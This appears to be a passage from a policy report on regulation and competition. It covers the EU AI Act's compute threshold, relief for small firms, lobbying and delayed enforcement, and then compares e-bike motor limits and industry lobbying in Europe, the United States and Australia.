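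France's regulator, the CNIL, issued the first fines over website cookies, the small files that hold many of these identifiers. It fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, then Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. Johnson and colleagues count these as GDPR penalties, but the CNIL relied on a separate EU directive on electronic privacy, which has no lead-regulator system. A company headquartered in Ireland could therefore still face a French investigation. Ireland has since imposed large fines on Facebook, so a headquarters there did not guarantee lenient treatment. The EU has also adopted new procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

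### The AI Act's threshold and its relief for small firms

The AI Act, which became law on August 1, 2024, is also a regulation. It bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with some other AI systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated only uses of AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

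Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", including safety evaluations, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can dispute this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

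Reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million in computing, assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. The $14 million excludes staff, data and failed attempts, but a well-funded start-up could afford it. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in 2023, only a handful of models were thought to exceed it. The Commission can raise the threshold, but until it does, smaller firms will cross it as computing gets cheaper, as Ball warned of such thresholds in general.

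Relief for small firms mostly concerns the high-risk rules. A quality management system is the set of internal procedures a company follows to show that its product complies, and originally only microenterprises could use a simplified one. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited revenue or assets. It also extended some other relief to "small mid-caps", the next size up, so that a growing company would not suddenly face the full burden. Like the American relief for small toy makers, the simplified system gives companies an easier way to show that they comply.

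The treatment of fines may matter more. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. A company with €10 million in revenue therefore risks €300,000 instead of €15 million. As passed in 2024, the Act did not give small developers of general-purpose models this lower limit, so they could be fined up to €15 million.

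One transitional rule favours companies that already sell high-risk AI systems. If a system is lawfully on the market before the new duties apply, its maker can keep selling identical copies without meeting those duties. A competitor that launches a similar system after that date must comply from the first sale. The advantage ends when the maker changes the design significantly. Software developers change their products often, so the exemption may be worth more to makers of machines that contain AI, whose designs stay the same for years.

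### What European developers and governments asked for

In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiation, the governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted the Act to regulate only the uses of AI, and developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France's Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha argued that strict rules would hold back Europe's few challengers to the American leaders. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he campaigned publicly against the proposed rules.

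Carpenter and Moss would call this attempt to weaken a rule corrosive if it served the industry at the public's expense. Unusually, newcomers led it, although the American companies that made most of the large models would have gained too. The three governments did not get their way, and the agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those above the threshold. The exemptions for open models suited Mistral, which had released its first models openly, but many academics and open-source developers had also asked for them. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament asked whether the campaign for a European champion had also served Microsoft.

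The Act left the details of the model rules to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that other participants had nothing comparable. Some consultation with developers is hard to avoid because they know most about how to test their own models. The complaint shows that access was unequal. Showing capture would also require a comparison of the drafts to establish that this access changed the text, and evidence that the change harmed the public.

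OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta could easily have afforded to comply, so it would have had less reason to refuse if the code had been designed to protect the leading developers. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it imposes no direct costs on most small developers.

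Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code cannot presume that they comply with the law, which they could do if they followed an official European technical standard. But the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission points developers to the code instead. The code, which the leading developers helped to shape, is the main practical guide to obeying the law for now.

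### The delay and the missing authorities

In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission proposed a delay that November in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, announced its approval in June 2026, and the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

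| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
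| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | none | December 2, 2026 |

The companies got a delay of 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products. This looks like successful lobbying, but the technical standards for high-risk AI were also late. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Without standards, each company would have had to work out what the law required, at a fixed cost that small companies are least able to bear. But companies that prepared early had already spent the money, and people whom a faulty hiring system might reject will wait 16 months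 longer for protection.

By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are largely cosmetic because they mainly delay its requirements.

The other reason for the delay was that many countries had not set up their regulators. Member states had to name theirs by August 2, 2025. In spring 2026 the European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, named a national contact point for only 8 of the 27 countries, and three of those were not final. Denmark still had no supervisor on August 6, 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

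The countries on the list chose different kinds of bodies. Italy named its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection office, Lithuania its telecoms regulator and Spain a new agency for AI. Each may look first for the problems it knows best. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found shortly before the 2025 deadline that many countries also planned to divide the work among several authorities. In a survey of national AI laws and bills since 2021, more than half apply the AI Act. Drawing on that survey, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, considers uneven enforcement a greater test of the single market than differing national rules.

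The amendments centralise part of the enforcement. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, already supervised general-purpose models. It now also has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built by the same corporate group that developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A company such as Google or OpenAI can therefore deal mostly with one regulator in Brussels. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model remains under national authorities, and may have to deal with several of them if it sells in several countries. Central supervision makes sense for products that reach the whole continent at once, but it gives the largest companies the most relief from fragmentation.

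Enforcement also depends on a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the Commission's new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter reports that several research and campaign groups signed an open letter calling for the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

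Researchers could measure the AI Act's effect on competition with a method used to study the GDPR, but it is too early to do this for most of the Act. Johnson and colleagues compared the market just before and just after a deadline, and the first deadline for high-risk systems, in December 2027, is a year away. Companies may change their plans before then, as some app developers may have done before the GDPR. To detect such changes, researchers will need records of who sells high-risk systems, and to whom, from well before the deadline.

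## Electric bicycles: how motor limits differ and what that does to sales

An electric bicycle, or e-bike, has pedals and a battery-powered motor. Most countries treat it as an ordinary bicycle if the motor stays within set limits on power and speed. Above those limits it is legally a moped or motorcycle, so the rider may need a licence, a number plate and insurance. In the EU the manufacturer also needs type approval, meaning an authority must approve the model before anyone can sell it for road use. The limits differ between countries and, in the United States and Australia, between states. E-bikes have sold in large numbers under several of these limits for years, so we can ask whether stricter or inconsistent rules slowed the industry.

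Lawmakers limit speed mainly because faster crashes do more harm. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a bike at 28 mph, the highest assisted speed that most American states allow, carries more than three times as much energy as the same bike at 15.5 mph, the European maximum. But a limit that is too low classes more bikes as mopeds, which teenagers, people who cannot drive and people who cannot afford insurance may be unable to use.

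A power limit restricts speed less directly than a speed limit does. On a flat road, with typical air and rolling resistance, a rider and bike weighing 100 kg together need about 160 watts to hold 25 km/h (15.5 mph), 310 watts to hold 20 mph and 780 watts to hold 28 mph. The rider might supply 100 of those watts. In Europe, where assistance stops at 25 km/h, a 250-watt motor is therefore more than enough on the flat, and extra power mostly helps with hills, heavy loads and acceleration. Climbing an 8% slope at 15 km/h takes about 330 watts just to lift the same 100 kg, and twice that for a cargo bike weighing 200 kg with its rider and load. But if someone disables the speed limit, a bike with a powerful motor can go much faster than one with a weak motor, which is a reason to cap power as well.

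### The limits in late 2026

| Place or category | Motor power | Assistance stops at | Throttle without pedalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 250 W continuous | 25 km/h (15.5 mph) | up to 6 km/h |
| United Kingdom | 250 W continuous | 15.5 mph | up to 6 km/h, or 15.5 mph with type approval |
| US federal product definition | under 750 W | 20 mph on the motor alone | allowed |
| US Class 1 | up to 750 W | 20 mph | none |
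| US Class 2 | up to 750 W | 20 mph | up to 20 mph |
| US Class 3 | up to 750 W | 28 mph | usually none |
| Australia, except New South Wales | 250 W continuous | 25 km/h | up to 6 km/h |
| New South Wales, until March 1, 2029 | 500 W continuous | 25 km/h | up to 6 km/h |

The US federal definition of an e-bike, adopted in 2002, puts e-bikes under the Consumer Product Safety Commission instead of the rules for motor vehicles. Its 20 mph limit applies to the speed a bike reaches on motor power alone, with a 170-pound rider on level ground, so a bike that helps a pedalling rider up to 28 mph can still qualify. Federal law determines what a company can sell as a bicycle, and the states decide who may ride it and where.

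European manufacturers build to EN 15194, a product standard that combines the EU's power and speed limits with tests of the frame, brakes, battery and resistance to tampering. For years it also influenced bikes sold far outside Europe. According to CleanTechnica's *Electric Bikes Are Triggering Mixed Regulatory Action Globally*, most Chinese and Taiwanese manufacturers designed their bikes with the EU market in mind, and smaller markets, including the United States, tended to get the same bikes because that was simplest.

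### Why 250 watts and 750 watts are closer than they look

Continuous power is the output a motor is rated to sustain, and peak power is the higher output it can give briefly, for example on a hill. European law limits only continuous power. Nearly every e-bike motor in Europe is labeled 250 watts or less, but Electrek's *750W e-bikes in Europe?* reports that the newest motors from Bosch, a leading German maker, can peak at around 600 watts. American e-bike motors commonly peak at 1,000 to 1,300 watts, about twice as much as the new Bosch motors, although the American legal limit is three times the European one.

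Some laws, including the American federal definition, give a number of watts without making clear which kind of power they mean. New Zealand Police's *E-bike rules you need to know before you ride* (2026) gives the country's limit as a "maximum power output" of 300 watts, above which a bike is a motor vehicle. If "maximum" meant peak power, an ordinary European bike with a 600-watt peak would need registration there.

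Since a 250-watt label allows this much peak power, raising the legal limit might change less than either side expects. The UK considered a 500-watt limit but abandoned it. The German industry association ZIV has proposed a 750-watt limit on peak power at the wheel.

### American states adopted similar rules, then diverged

In late 2017, researchers in Portland, Oregon, surveyed e-bike laws across the American states and Canadian provinces. According to CleanTechnica's summary, only 42 of 63 jurisdictions had rules specifically for e-bikes, and the others applied older rules for low-speed motorized bicycles. Most jurisdictions required pedals. Speed limits ranged from 19 to 31 mph and power limits from 500 to 1,500 watts, though some places had no speed limit and some had no power limit.

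The three-class system in the table replaced much of this variety. California adopted it in 2015, the American bicycle industry promoted it as a model law for other states, and by the mid-2020s roughly 40 states had some version of it. Manufacturers can put one label on a bike for most of the country, and a park or city can admit the slower classes to a path and keep the fastest out. But states changed the model when they adopted it. In California, Class 3 means a bike that reaches 28 mph with pedalling, while in New York State it means a bike with a throttle that works up to 25 mph, and only New York City allows those bikes.

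After 2022, injuries, deaths and battery fires led to a new round of laws. In 2024 California banned throttles on Class 1 and Class 3 bikes, apart from a walking-speed aid, and required independent battery testing for bikes sold from 2026. Separate laws let local governments in Marin County bar riders under 16 from throttle-powered Class 2 bikes, and let those in San Diego County bar riders under 12 from Class 1 and 2 bikes. A child may now be allowed to ride an electric bike in one Californian county but not in another.

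New York City's main concern was fire. Since September 2023, e-bikes sold there have had to be certified to UL 2849, an American standard for their electrical systems. The city's fire department counted 268 fires from e-bike and similar batteries in 2023 and 277 in 2024. Deaths fell from 18 to 6, but 2023 was an unusually bad year, and six people had also died in 2022. The law applies to new sales, so older batteries stayed in use. A motor limit would have prevented few of these fires, because a 250-watt bike can also have a badly made battery.

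### New Jersey's registration law

New Jersey went further than other states. *New Jersey's New E-Bike Laws* (Von Hagen and Cain, 2026) describes three fatal crashes in 2025 that prompted the legislation. In Somers Point, a driver killed a 14-year-old who was using a marked crossing. In Scotch Plains, a 13-year-old riding an electric device died in a collision with a landscaping truck. It is unclear whether the device was legally an e-bike, and it may have been an electric motorcycle. In Cranford, a driver travelling at about 70 mph hit and killed two 17-year-olds, and prosecutors charged the driver with murder. Requiring the riders to have a licence or number plate would not have prevented the Cranford deaths.

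New Jersey legislators introduced the bill in November 2025, and Governor Phil Murphy signed it on January 19, 2026. It replaced the three classes with three new categories and required licences and registration even for slow e-bikes. It also banned online sales of the fastest category for a year. Most other states that regulate e-bikes aim their licence and insurance requirements at faster machines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

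The law's drafting caused confusion. In January the newspaper reported that every e-bike would need insurance. In July, when the law took effect, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.J. e-bike law requiring registration, insurance now in effect* (2026) reported that only the faster group needed it. Von Hagen and Cain found the final text inconsistent about insurance, number plates and low-speed bikes. They also point out that some bikes have nowhere to put a plate.

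New Jersey had issued about 4,100 registrations by July 15. If its residents bought e-bikes at the national rate, they bought around 30,000 in 2022 alone, so most owners had probably not registered. Manufacturers can still sell the same slow e-bike in New Jersey as in Pennsylvania, and most of the burden falls on riders. Someone from Philadelphia who rides into New Jersey has to register the bike there, and needs a New Jersey permit if they have no driver's licence. Von Hagen and Cain expect the rules to burden older and disabled people, delivery workers and people on low incomes the most. The state waived its own fees for the first year, but that doesn't help riders who cannot take the licensing test.

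The national injury figures behind such laws are hard to interpret. Columbia University researchers found that e-bike injuries rose 293% between 2019 and 2022, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. Over the same years, annual sales rose about 280%, from 287,000 to 1.1 million, according to the US Department of Energy. Much of the increase in injuries may therefore be due to more people riding, though annual sales are only a rough guide to how much people ride. Von Hagen and Cain also cite research from the Mineta Transportation Institute, which found that crashes on legal low-speed e-bikes were relatively rare and that many safety problems came from overpowered machines sold as e-bikes. New Jersey's police reports record e-bike riders as pedestrians, so the state will struggle to tell whether its law works.

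### New South Wales went to 500 watts and back

Australia started with one definition of an e-bike. In May 2012 the federal government adopted the European standard EN 15194, so a bike that met it could have a motor of up to 250 watts. A separate category allowed up to 200 watts. In 2021 the government removed the standard from the import rules because it wanted a simpler definition and was concerned that people had to pay to read the standard. Bicycle Industries Australia and We Ride Australia complain in *E-bike regulation* (2025), a letter to two federal ministers, that nobody consulted the industry. According to the letter, Australia's eight states and territories had five definitions of an e-bike between them by July 2025.

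New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, raised its limit on continuous power from 250 to 500 watts in 2023, according to the law firm JB Solicitors. It kept the 25 km/h cut-off. No other state followed. In December 2025 New South Wales announced that it would return to 250 watts. A rider died in a collision with a garbage truck in central Sydney the same day, according to the motoring organisation NRMA.

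New South Wales will return to a 250-watt limit slowly. A 500-watt bike remains legal on the state's roads until March 1, 2029, when the limit drops to 250 watts and every e-bike will have to meet EN 15194. NSW Government's *Minimum age to ride an e-bike is a path to safer streets* explains that owners bought their bikes legally and that an e-bike typically lasts about three years. The EN 15194 requirement will also exclude some 250-watt bikes. Bicycle NSW, a riders' group, wants a programme for the thousands of bikes that already comply but have no sticker to prove it, or that lack certification on a technicality unrelated to power.

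Queensland gave riders much less time. Its rules changed on July 1, 2026, and bikes must have an EN 15194 label by February 28, 2027, according to StreetSmarts, the state's road safety programme. For two years after that date, a 250-watt bike without the label will be illegal in Queensland but legal across the state border.

Agencies within New South Wales also applied different definitions. NSW Fair Trading, which regulates consumer products, set up a scheme to certify e-bikes as electrically safe. Bikes of less than 500 watts could meet the Australian standard, EN 15194 or UL 2849, while more powerful ones had to meet UL 2849, according to the legal firm Go To Court. UL 2849 does not test the frame. Some sellers chose it because their bikes could not pass EN 15194, according to Bicycle Industries Australia's *Submission to the Victorian Energy Commission Review into Ebike Certification*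 (2026). These sellers then advertised their bikes as safe and legal, and police impounded some of the same models for breaking the road rules. A careful manufacturer could have met both sets of rules, but they still conflicted in practice because buyers had an official certificate for a bike that was illegal to ride on the road.

A wider gap remains between sales law and road law, because shops can sell machines for use on private land that exceed the road limits. Some go faster than 50 km/h, as Andrew Leigh, the federal minister responsible for consumer policy, complains in *National e-bike rules necessary to prevent disasters* (2026). St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney treated 45 emergency trauma patients from e-bike crashes in 2023, 103 in 2024 and more than 200 in 2025. About half of the 2025 patients needed admission and one in ten needed intensive care. Leigh accepts that the number of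 riders has grown enormously, so the figures do not prove that each trip has become more dangerous, and they do not separate legal bikes from illegal ones.

The state has meanwhile strengthened enforcement. A law described in NSW Government's *Fire up the crusher* (2026) allows police to seize illegal e-bikes and the transport department to crush them. Police will also have portable rollers to test whether the motor cuts out at 25 km/h. Without them, an officer has to judge from how the bike behaves.

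Australia is returning to a single national rule. In November 2025 the federal government agreed to restore EN 15194 to the import rules, as the cycling groups and the bicycle industry had asked, according to Bicycle Queensland's *BQ celebrates the Commonwealth’s reinstatement of e-bike standards*. A year later the federal consumer agency was consulting on a national standard for all e-bikes on sale, which might limit their power and speed. Recommendations are expected in early 2027, according to Treasury Ministers' *Protecting Australians from unsafe e-bikes* (2026).

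### One bicycle for almost every market

A pedal-assisted bike with a 250-watt motor that cuts out at 25 km/h is within the power and speed limits of every place in the table. New Zealand allows it too, if its 300-watt limit refers to rated power. The motor rules are therefore largely compatible, since a manufacturer can meet them all by meeting the strictest. Riders in New Jersey still have to register.

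Many manufacturers choose not to build all their bikes to the strictest limit, because customers in looser markets want more speed and power. When CleanTechnica surveyed the industry, California was the only American state with enough people and e-bikes to justify its own models. Its limits of 750 watts and 20 mph had become the usual American specification, except where shops stocked European models. New South Wales has about a fifth of California's population, and Bicycle NSW says that very few products were developed for the state's 500-watt limit because the market was so small. A small market with looser limits therefore tends to get bikes built to the strictest rule, while a large market can get its own models.

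A company can build one strong motor for several countries and use software to limit its power differently in each, which costs less than building several motors. But buyers can often remove the limit, sometimes with a switch on the handlebars. New South Wales therefore classifies a motor by the power it can produce without the software limit, so a 750-watt motor restricted to 250 watts is illegal there. The rule closes the loophole, but it also requires companies to fit a different motor for that market.

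Testing is another cost that compatible motor limits do not remove. California accepts either EN 15194 or UL 2849 for batteries, but New York City's law names only UL 2849, so a European bike that meets every motor limit may still need a second certificate. In 2025 the Australian state of Victoria was considering a standard written for household appliances. Bicycle Industries Australia objected that no other jurisdiction tested e-bikes to it, and that Victoria was only about 0.15% of the world market. A brand that sells 100,000 e-bikes a year worldwide might sell 150 in Victoria. If a special test for one model cost $15,000, it would add $100 to the cost of each bike. For a brand selling a tenth as many, it would add $1,000, and the brand would probably stop selling in Victoria.

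Bicycle Industries Australia says that leading international brands left New South Wales over its certification scheme. The association represents importers and shops, which have an interest in cheaper testing, but it also wants the EN 15194 standard to be compulsory, so its complaint is not simply about strictness. Its members mostly sell bikes that already meet the standard, while the cheap bikes that foreign sellers ship directly to customers often do not.

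Differences in timing can also leave shops with stock they cannot sell. In March 2024 Australia's consumer regulator decided to accept bicycle helmets that met European or American standards. Eighteen months later one state had still not changed its road rules to match. By then importers had decided to stop bringing in helmets tested to the Australian standard, leaving that state at risk of having almost no legal helmets on sale. A retailer in Sydney with 500-watt bikes has a similar problem, because riders in other states cannot use them on the road and the local market for them ends in 2029.

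Uncertainty about the rules exposes riders and repairers to financial risk. Insurers told bicycle shops in New South Wales that their policies would not cover work on overpowered e-bikes, even ones that Fair Trading had certified. Insurers also tend to treat any bike above 250 watts or 25 km/h as a motor vehicle, according to the industry's 2025 letter, which can leave a rider personally liable after a crash.

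### Did low limits hold back sales?

Europeans buy far more e-bikes than Americans despite a 250-watt motor limit, which suggests that the limit does not put off large numbers of buyers. The figures below come from the European and German bicycle industry associations and the US Department of Energy.

| Market | Sales in 2019 | Sales in 2022 | Per 1,000 people in 2022 | Rule changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
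| EU and UK | 3.4 million | 5.5 million | 11 | none to the 250 W limit |
| Germany | 1.36 million | 2.2 million | 26 | none to the 250 W limit |
| United States | 287,000 | 1.1 million | 3 | more states adopted the three classes |

Germans bought about eight times as many e-bikes per person as Americans did, under a legal power limit one-third as high. A market can therefore be very large despite a low limit. But Germany also has more cycle lanes and shorter journeys than most of the United States, and a tax break for bikes leased through employers, so the comparison cannot show whether the limit raised or lowered sales. People in hilly towns, or with children and shopping to carry, might well have bought more powerful bikes if they could.

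American sales grew almost fourfold, while European sales rose about 60%. The three-class system may have helped by making the rules clear to buyers and shops. But American sales started from a low base, and the pandemic increased demand for bicycles on both continents. Fuel prices rose sharply in 2022, and some American cities and states offered subsidies. The EU has charged heavy duties on Chinese e-bikes since 2018, which raises their price for Europeans regardless of the motor limit. American totals also combine states that adopted the three classes with states that did not. German sales slipped to about 2.1 million in 2023 under the same motor limit as before, so other causes can clearly change sales on their own.

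Australia comes closer to an experiment, because New South Wales doubled its limit to 500 watts in 2023 while neighbouring Victoria and Queensland did not. The state now has an estimated 760,000 e-bikes, about one for every eleven residents, and its government says the 2023 change "opened the floodgates". But sales were growing nationwide, and the industry says e-bikes made up a quarter of all bicycles sold in Australia by 2025. WeRide, the cycling group that co-signed the 2025 letter, blames the spread of overpowered bikes on the federal import change of 2021, which affected every state. Many of the bikes that alarmed the public have throttles or speeds that were illegal under either limit. If few manufacturers ever made bikes for the 500-watt market, as Bicycle NSW says, then most of the 760,000 are either ordinary 250-watt bikes or illegal ones, and the higher limit can explain only a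 small part of the growth.

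## Electric bicycles: who gains when the limit is redrawn

Europe may change its 250-watt limit, and motor makers have a lot at stake in the new rules. A proposal from the German bicycle industry association ZIV (2025) would keep the current limits on continuous power and speed and add several more. The motor could deliver at most 750 watts at the wheel, even briefly. The assistance ratio, which is the motor's power divided by the rider's, could be no higher than 4, or 6 at speeds up to 15 km/h. A loaded bike could weigh up to 250 kg, or 300 kg if it has wheels side by side. Commercial cargo bikes above 300 kg would get their own category and rules.

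ZIV wants to restrict its own members' products because it fears stricter rules for e-bikes. In Germany an e-bike rider needs no licence, insurance or helmet and can use cycle paths. ZIV's *Questions about e-bikes/EPACS* argues that if companies keep competing on power, e-bikes will come to resemble mopeds and legislators will eventually treat them as such. Riders would then have to be at least 16, with a licence, an insurance plate and a motorcycle helmet, and could not tow a trailer or carry a child seat. New Jersey now requires registration even for slow e-bikes, which suggests that ZIV's fear is reasonable.

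The choice of 750 watts is harder to defend. ZIV took the number from American law and says it has proved a practical compromise there. But ZIV's limit applies to peak power, and many American motors would fail it because they peak well above 750 watts.

Few European e-bikes would exceed the proposed power limit. More than 95% of e-bikes on sale operate well below it, according to ZIV (2025). The best-known exception is the Avinox, a mountain bike motor from the Chinese drone maker DJI. It peaks at 850 watts and can deliver 1,000 watts for 30 seconds, according to BikeRadar's *Is the definition of an ebike about to change?* DJI could probably comply by lowering the peak in software, but the motor would lose one of its main selling points.

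### A loaded bike on an 8% hill

The proposal's critics say it would exclude older and disabled people and families carrying loads. Whether it would depends on how much power a hill takes. At a steady speed, most of the power goes into lifting the weight. For a cargo bike that weighs 180 kg with its rider and load, an 8% slope at 10 km/h (2.78 metres a second) takes

180 × 9.81 × 0.08 × 2.78 ≈ 390 watts

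and the tyres and air resistance add about 40 more. An ordinary bike weighing 100 kg with its rider needs about 240 watts in all. At a ratio of 4, the rider has to supply a fifth of the total, and at a ratio of 6, a seventh.

| Weight with rider and load | Power needed at 10 km/h on 8% | Rider's part at a ratio of 4 | Rider's part at a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 240 W | 48 W | 34 W |
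| 180 kg | 430 W | 86 W | 61 W |
| 300 kg | 710 W | 142 W | 101 W |

With a ratio of 4, someone who can pedal at 100 watts gets 500 watts in total and climbs easily with the 180 kg bike. Someone who can manage only 60 watts gets 300 and slows to about 7 km/h. ZIV's higher ratio for low speeds gives the weaker rider 420 watts, almost enough to hold 10 km/h. On a 12% slope, though, the same rider would slow to about 7 km/h even with the higher ratio. Annick Roetynck, who manages LEVA-EU, a trade association for light electric vehicles, warns that people on heavy cargo bikes can fall over if the motor gives too little support uphill.

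The motor needs less than 750 watts in every row of the table. Under ZIV's ratios, the cap affects only people who pedal harder than 125 watts at low speed, or about 190 watts above 15 km/h. So the ratio, not the cap, holds back weaker riders. Hannes Neupert, an industry veteran and fierce critic of ZIV, called the 750-watt limit an attack on disabled people, children, the elderly and families, but his objection mostly targets the wrong number. He has a better case for the heaviest loads. He wants cargo bikes to climb steep hills at 15 km/h or more, and at that speed a 250 kg bike needs about 900 watts on an 8% slope.

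ZIV answers that its limits apply to the vehicle and do not reduce the help that a weaker rider gets. But a cap on the assistance ratio does reduce that help, because the motor gives less to anyone who pedals less. Current European law sets no such cap for ordinary e-bikes, so a manufacturer can let riders get full power from a light push on the pedals. ZIV also says that vehicles for disabled people should have their own category, with suitable rules. That would help if legislators created the category at the same time as the limits.

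Neupert would set no power limit. Instead, according to road.cc, the highest speed at which the motor assists would depend on how hard the rider pedals. This would allow strong motors on hills but prevent an e-bike from going fast when its rider barely pedals.

### Does a lower ratio make riders safer?

EU law already limits motor power to four times the rider's pedal power on fast e-bikes, which assist up to 45 km/h and count legally as mopeds. The European Commission commissioned research on whether that limit affected safety, and *Study on the assistance factor (auxiliary propulsion power and actual pedal power)* (Guy, 2019) found no firm evidence that it made the bikes safer or less safe.

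Only two earlier studies had addressed the question. In one, Groß had a manufacturer reprogram a motor to give either full power or none. The bike was hard to control, and Groß concluded that the law needed to limit the ratio. Guy rejected this reasoning because the experiment had tested a crude on-off control, not a high ratio. In the other study, Rotthier and colleagues simulated a rider producing 100 watts with a ratio of 4. On a 4% slope, the bike could hold only 27 km/h on roads it had to share with cars. They argued that the limit discriminated against weaker riders, but they did not measure crashes either.

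Fast e-bikes made up about 1% of European e-bike sales, and German police recorded only about 400 collisions a year involving them, so crash records could not show whether the limit improves safety. It may have a benefit that nobody could detect. Guy's results also apply only loosely to ordinary e-bikes. The companies and associations Guy consulted mostly valued the ratio as a way to tell a bicycle from a moped, and none of them could point to evidence on safety. ZIV's case also rests mainly on legal status.

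A ratio also costs money to build in and to verify. The bike has to measure how hard the rider pushes as well as how fast the pedals turn. Cheap e-bikes that detect only whether the pedals are moving would need another sensor, while makers whose motors already measure pedalling force would have less to change. LEVA-EU, which the study calls LEVA, knew of only six organisations able to carry out the official test.

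### The charge against Bosch

Bosch, a ZIV member, is one of the world's largest makers of e-bike motors. Roetynck calls ZIV's plan protectionism and says Bosch wants to stop anything that would compete with conventional e-bikes (BikeRadar, *A battle over ebike regulations is causing havoc in the cycling industry*). Neupert says Bosch has "fallen behind" in motor technology and is trying to slow its rivals (BikeRadar, *“Gobsmacked”: Bosch accused of protectionism over potential changes to ebike definition*). In May 2025, a month after ZIV published its proposal, Bosch raised the peak power of its leading mountain bike motor to 750 watts, the proposed limit.

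Tim Salatzki, ZIV's chief technology officer, replies that Bosch is one of 140 members and that the association reached its position by consensus after more than a year and a half of discussion. The head of Bosch's e-bike business says the company took part in ZIV's working groups as other members did. In autumn 2025 ZIV put the limits to its members again, and thirteen makers of drive systems took part. Some votes were unanimous, and the rest passed with more than 80% in favour.

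These replies partly answer the charge that Bosch dictated the plan, but not the charge of protectionism, because established companies can all agree on a limit that mainly hurts newcomers. CONEBI, then the European industry association, also supported the plan, but its support is not independent confirmation because Salatzki also headed the CONEBI working group that adopted the same position. Roetynck says the plan failed to win a majority in an EU working group in November 2024. LEVA-EU has its own interest in the outcome, because some of its roughly 65 members want to sell vehicles that ZIV's definition would exclude.

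Bosch told Guy in 2019 that the ratio was important for distinguishing fast e-bikes from mopeds. That was five years before DJI launched the Avinox, so Bosch is unlikely to have thought of the ratio as a way to keep DJI out. The 2019 statement is weaker evidence about Bosch's motives for the 750-watt cap, which is the part that DJI's motor would fail.

The charge of capture fails for now by Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because no law has changed. The industry is clearly seeking the limits, and Bosch has a plausible motive. But if the EU adopted the plan, critics would still have to show that it served the public worse than the current rules. The lack of safety evidence for the ratio would strengthen their case, and the risk of e-bikes losing bicycle status would weaken it. Salatzki's example of that risk is weak, though. He cites accidents in the Netherlands involving fatbikes,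 moped-like e-bikes that often exceed 25 km/h. Those bikes are already illegal, so the remedy is enforcement. A limit measured at the wheel might make enforcement easier, because police could check it on a roadside test bench.

Entrenchment would be easier to show. Bikes outside the new definition would need type approval, which LEVA-EU says would shield incumbents and stifle start-ups. ZIV's *Elektrofahrräder müssen Fahrräder bleiben* (2025) describes the same burden in arguing against type approval for ordinary e-bikes. It lists outside testing, regular audits and delays to new designs, and says small and medium-sized manufacturers would suffer most.

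The current limit may have a similar history. Roetynck (2025) writes that EU officials copied the 250 watts and 25 km/h from a popular Yamaha model in 1999, with little analysis. When the EU revised the law in the early 2010s, a committee of the European Parliament voted to drop the power limit for bikes that assist only up to 25 km/h. CONEBI, an industry group, and the European Cyclists' Federation, a public-interest group, objected, and the full Parliament kept the limit. Yandle described this pairing of industry and public-interest groups, but Roetynck lobbied for the change and is not a neutral source.

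### Where the European revision stands

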